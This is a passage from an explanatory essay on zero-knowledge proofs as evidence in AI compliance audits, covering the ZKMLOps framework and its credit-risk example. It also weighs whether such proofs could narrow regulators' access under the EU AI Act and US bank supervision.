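so the oldest group gets at least 25 points. The proof needs no test data and no estimate of anyone's race. It still wouldn't establish that the scoring system was statistically sound, which is a separate condition.

### Proofs in ordinary compliance work

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, propose a way to fit proofs into the routine work of building and checking models. Their framework, ZKMLOps, organises existing proof systems into a repeatable audit. In the main example, a bank proves to an auditing company that its approved model produced a credit-risk score:

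1. The bank records the purpose of the audit, the model, the chosen proof system and that system's weaknesses.
2. It publishes a hash of the weights, the compiled circuit and any tables the circuit uses.
3. It also publishes the root of a hash tree containing inputs that the regulator has validated.
4. It proves that the committed model produced the score from one of those inputs.
5. The auditor verifies the proof and goes through the rest of the regulatory checklist.

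Proving one result from a network with 7,800 parameters took 0.74 seconds. On small models, the audit software around the proof took 29 to 38 per cent of the total time. That share shrinks for larger models because the software still adds only about half a second.

The proof alone doesn't justify the example's final verdict of "compliant" or "non compliant". Each audit checks a single calculation and doesn't measure whether the bank's scores are accurate or fair, as Scaramuzza and colleagues note in their account of the checklist. The auditor must also confirm where the inputs came from, whether the proved statement matches the legal requirement, and whether the bank runs the committed model in practice. The team plans to add fairness checks and try the framework in industry.

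A proof may also stop being good evidence over time, because a large quantum computer could break the chosen proof system. The team accepts this risk because it expects the proof to matter for only five to ten years. The AI Act requires providers to keep a high-risk system's documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so a trusted record of when the auditor received the proof would be a sensible precaution.

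### Whether a proof should reduce access

Supporters argue that proofs protect trade secrets and customers' data. Uddin and colleagues describe current bank supervision as a slow exchange of reports, data and sometimes model weights, in which every additional reviewer could leak the material. A bank could also produce a proof for each new version of a model, and another examiner could check it years later without asking for the files again.

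The trade-secret argument for zero-knowledge audits is strongest for outsiders with no right to see the model, such as customers or a bank buying from a vendor. It is weaker for public authorities, because US bank examiners can already inspect a bank's records and the AI Act requires authorities and notified bodies to keep what they obtain confidential. For them, the main benefits would be saving time and reducing the damage from a leak.

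A more basic objection is that these laws require things a score can't provide. Under the AI Act, a person seriously affected by a high-risk system's decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Regulation B entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the rejection. A proof that the certified model rejected an applicant provides neither. Uddin and colleagues also warn that a limit set too loosely would produce "cryptographically-verified false assurance".

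Proofs could leave an auditor with less access than before. Because Annex VII grants access in stages, a provider could argue that a proof of accuracy is a reasonable means of checking, so the notified body hasn't yet shown that it needs the model. The body might want the weights to look for a hidden rule that its test cases never triggered, and the proof wouldn't reveal whether one exists. In a lawsuit like the one over nH Predict, a company could similarly cite a certificate when it objects to producing its code.

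Regulators could prevent this by stating that a proof never limits their right to documents, data or the model. They could also inspect a random sample of certified models in full to find what the proofs missed. Providers would then gain less secrecy from supplying proofs, but would still save time on routine checks.

None of the three regimes names zero-knowledge proofs as accepted evidence, and neither ZKMLOps nor ZK-SR117 reports that a regulator has accepted one of its proofs. ZK-SR117 would also need a public registry of audits and signing keys for examiners, which Uddin and colleagues say neither the OCC nor the Federal Reserve has in operation. For now, a company could submit a proof but should expect to supply the usual documents as well.
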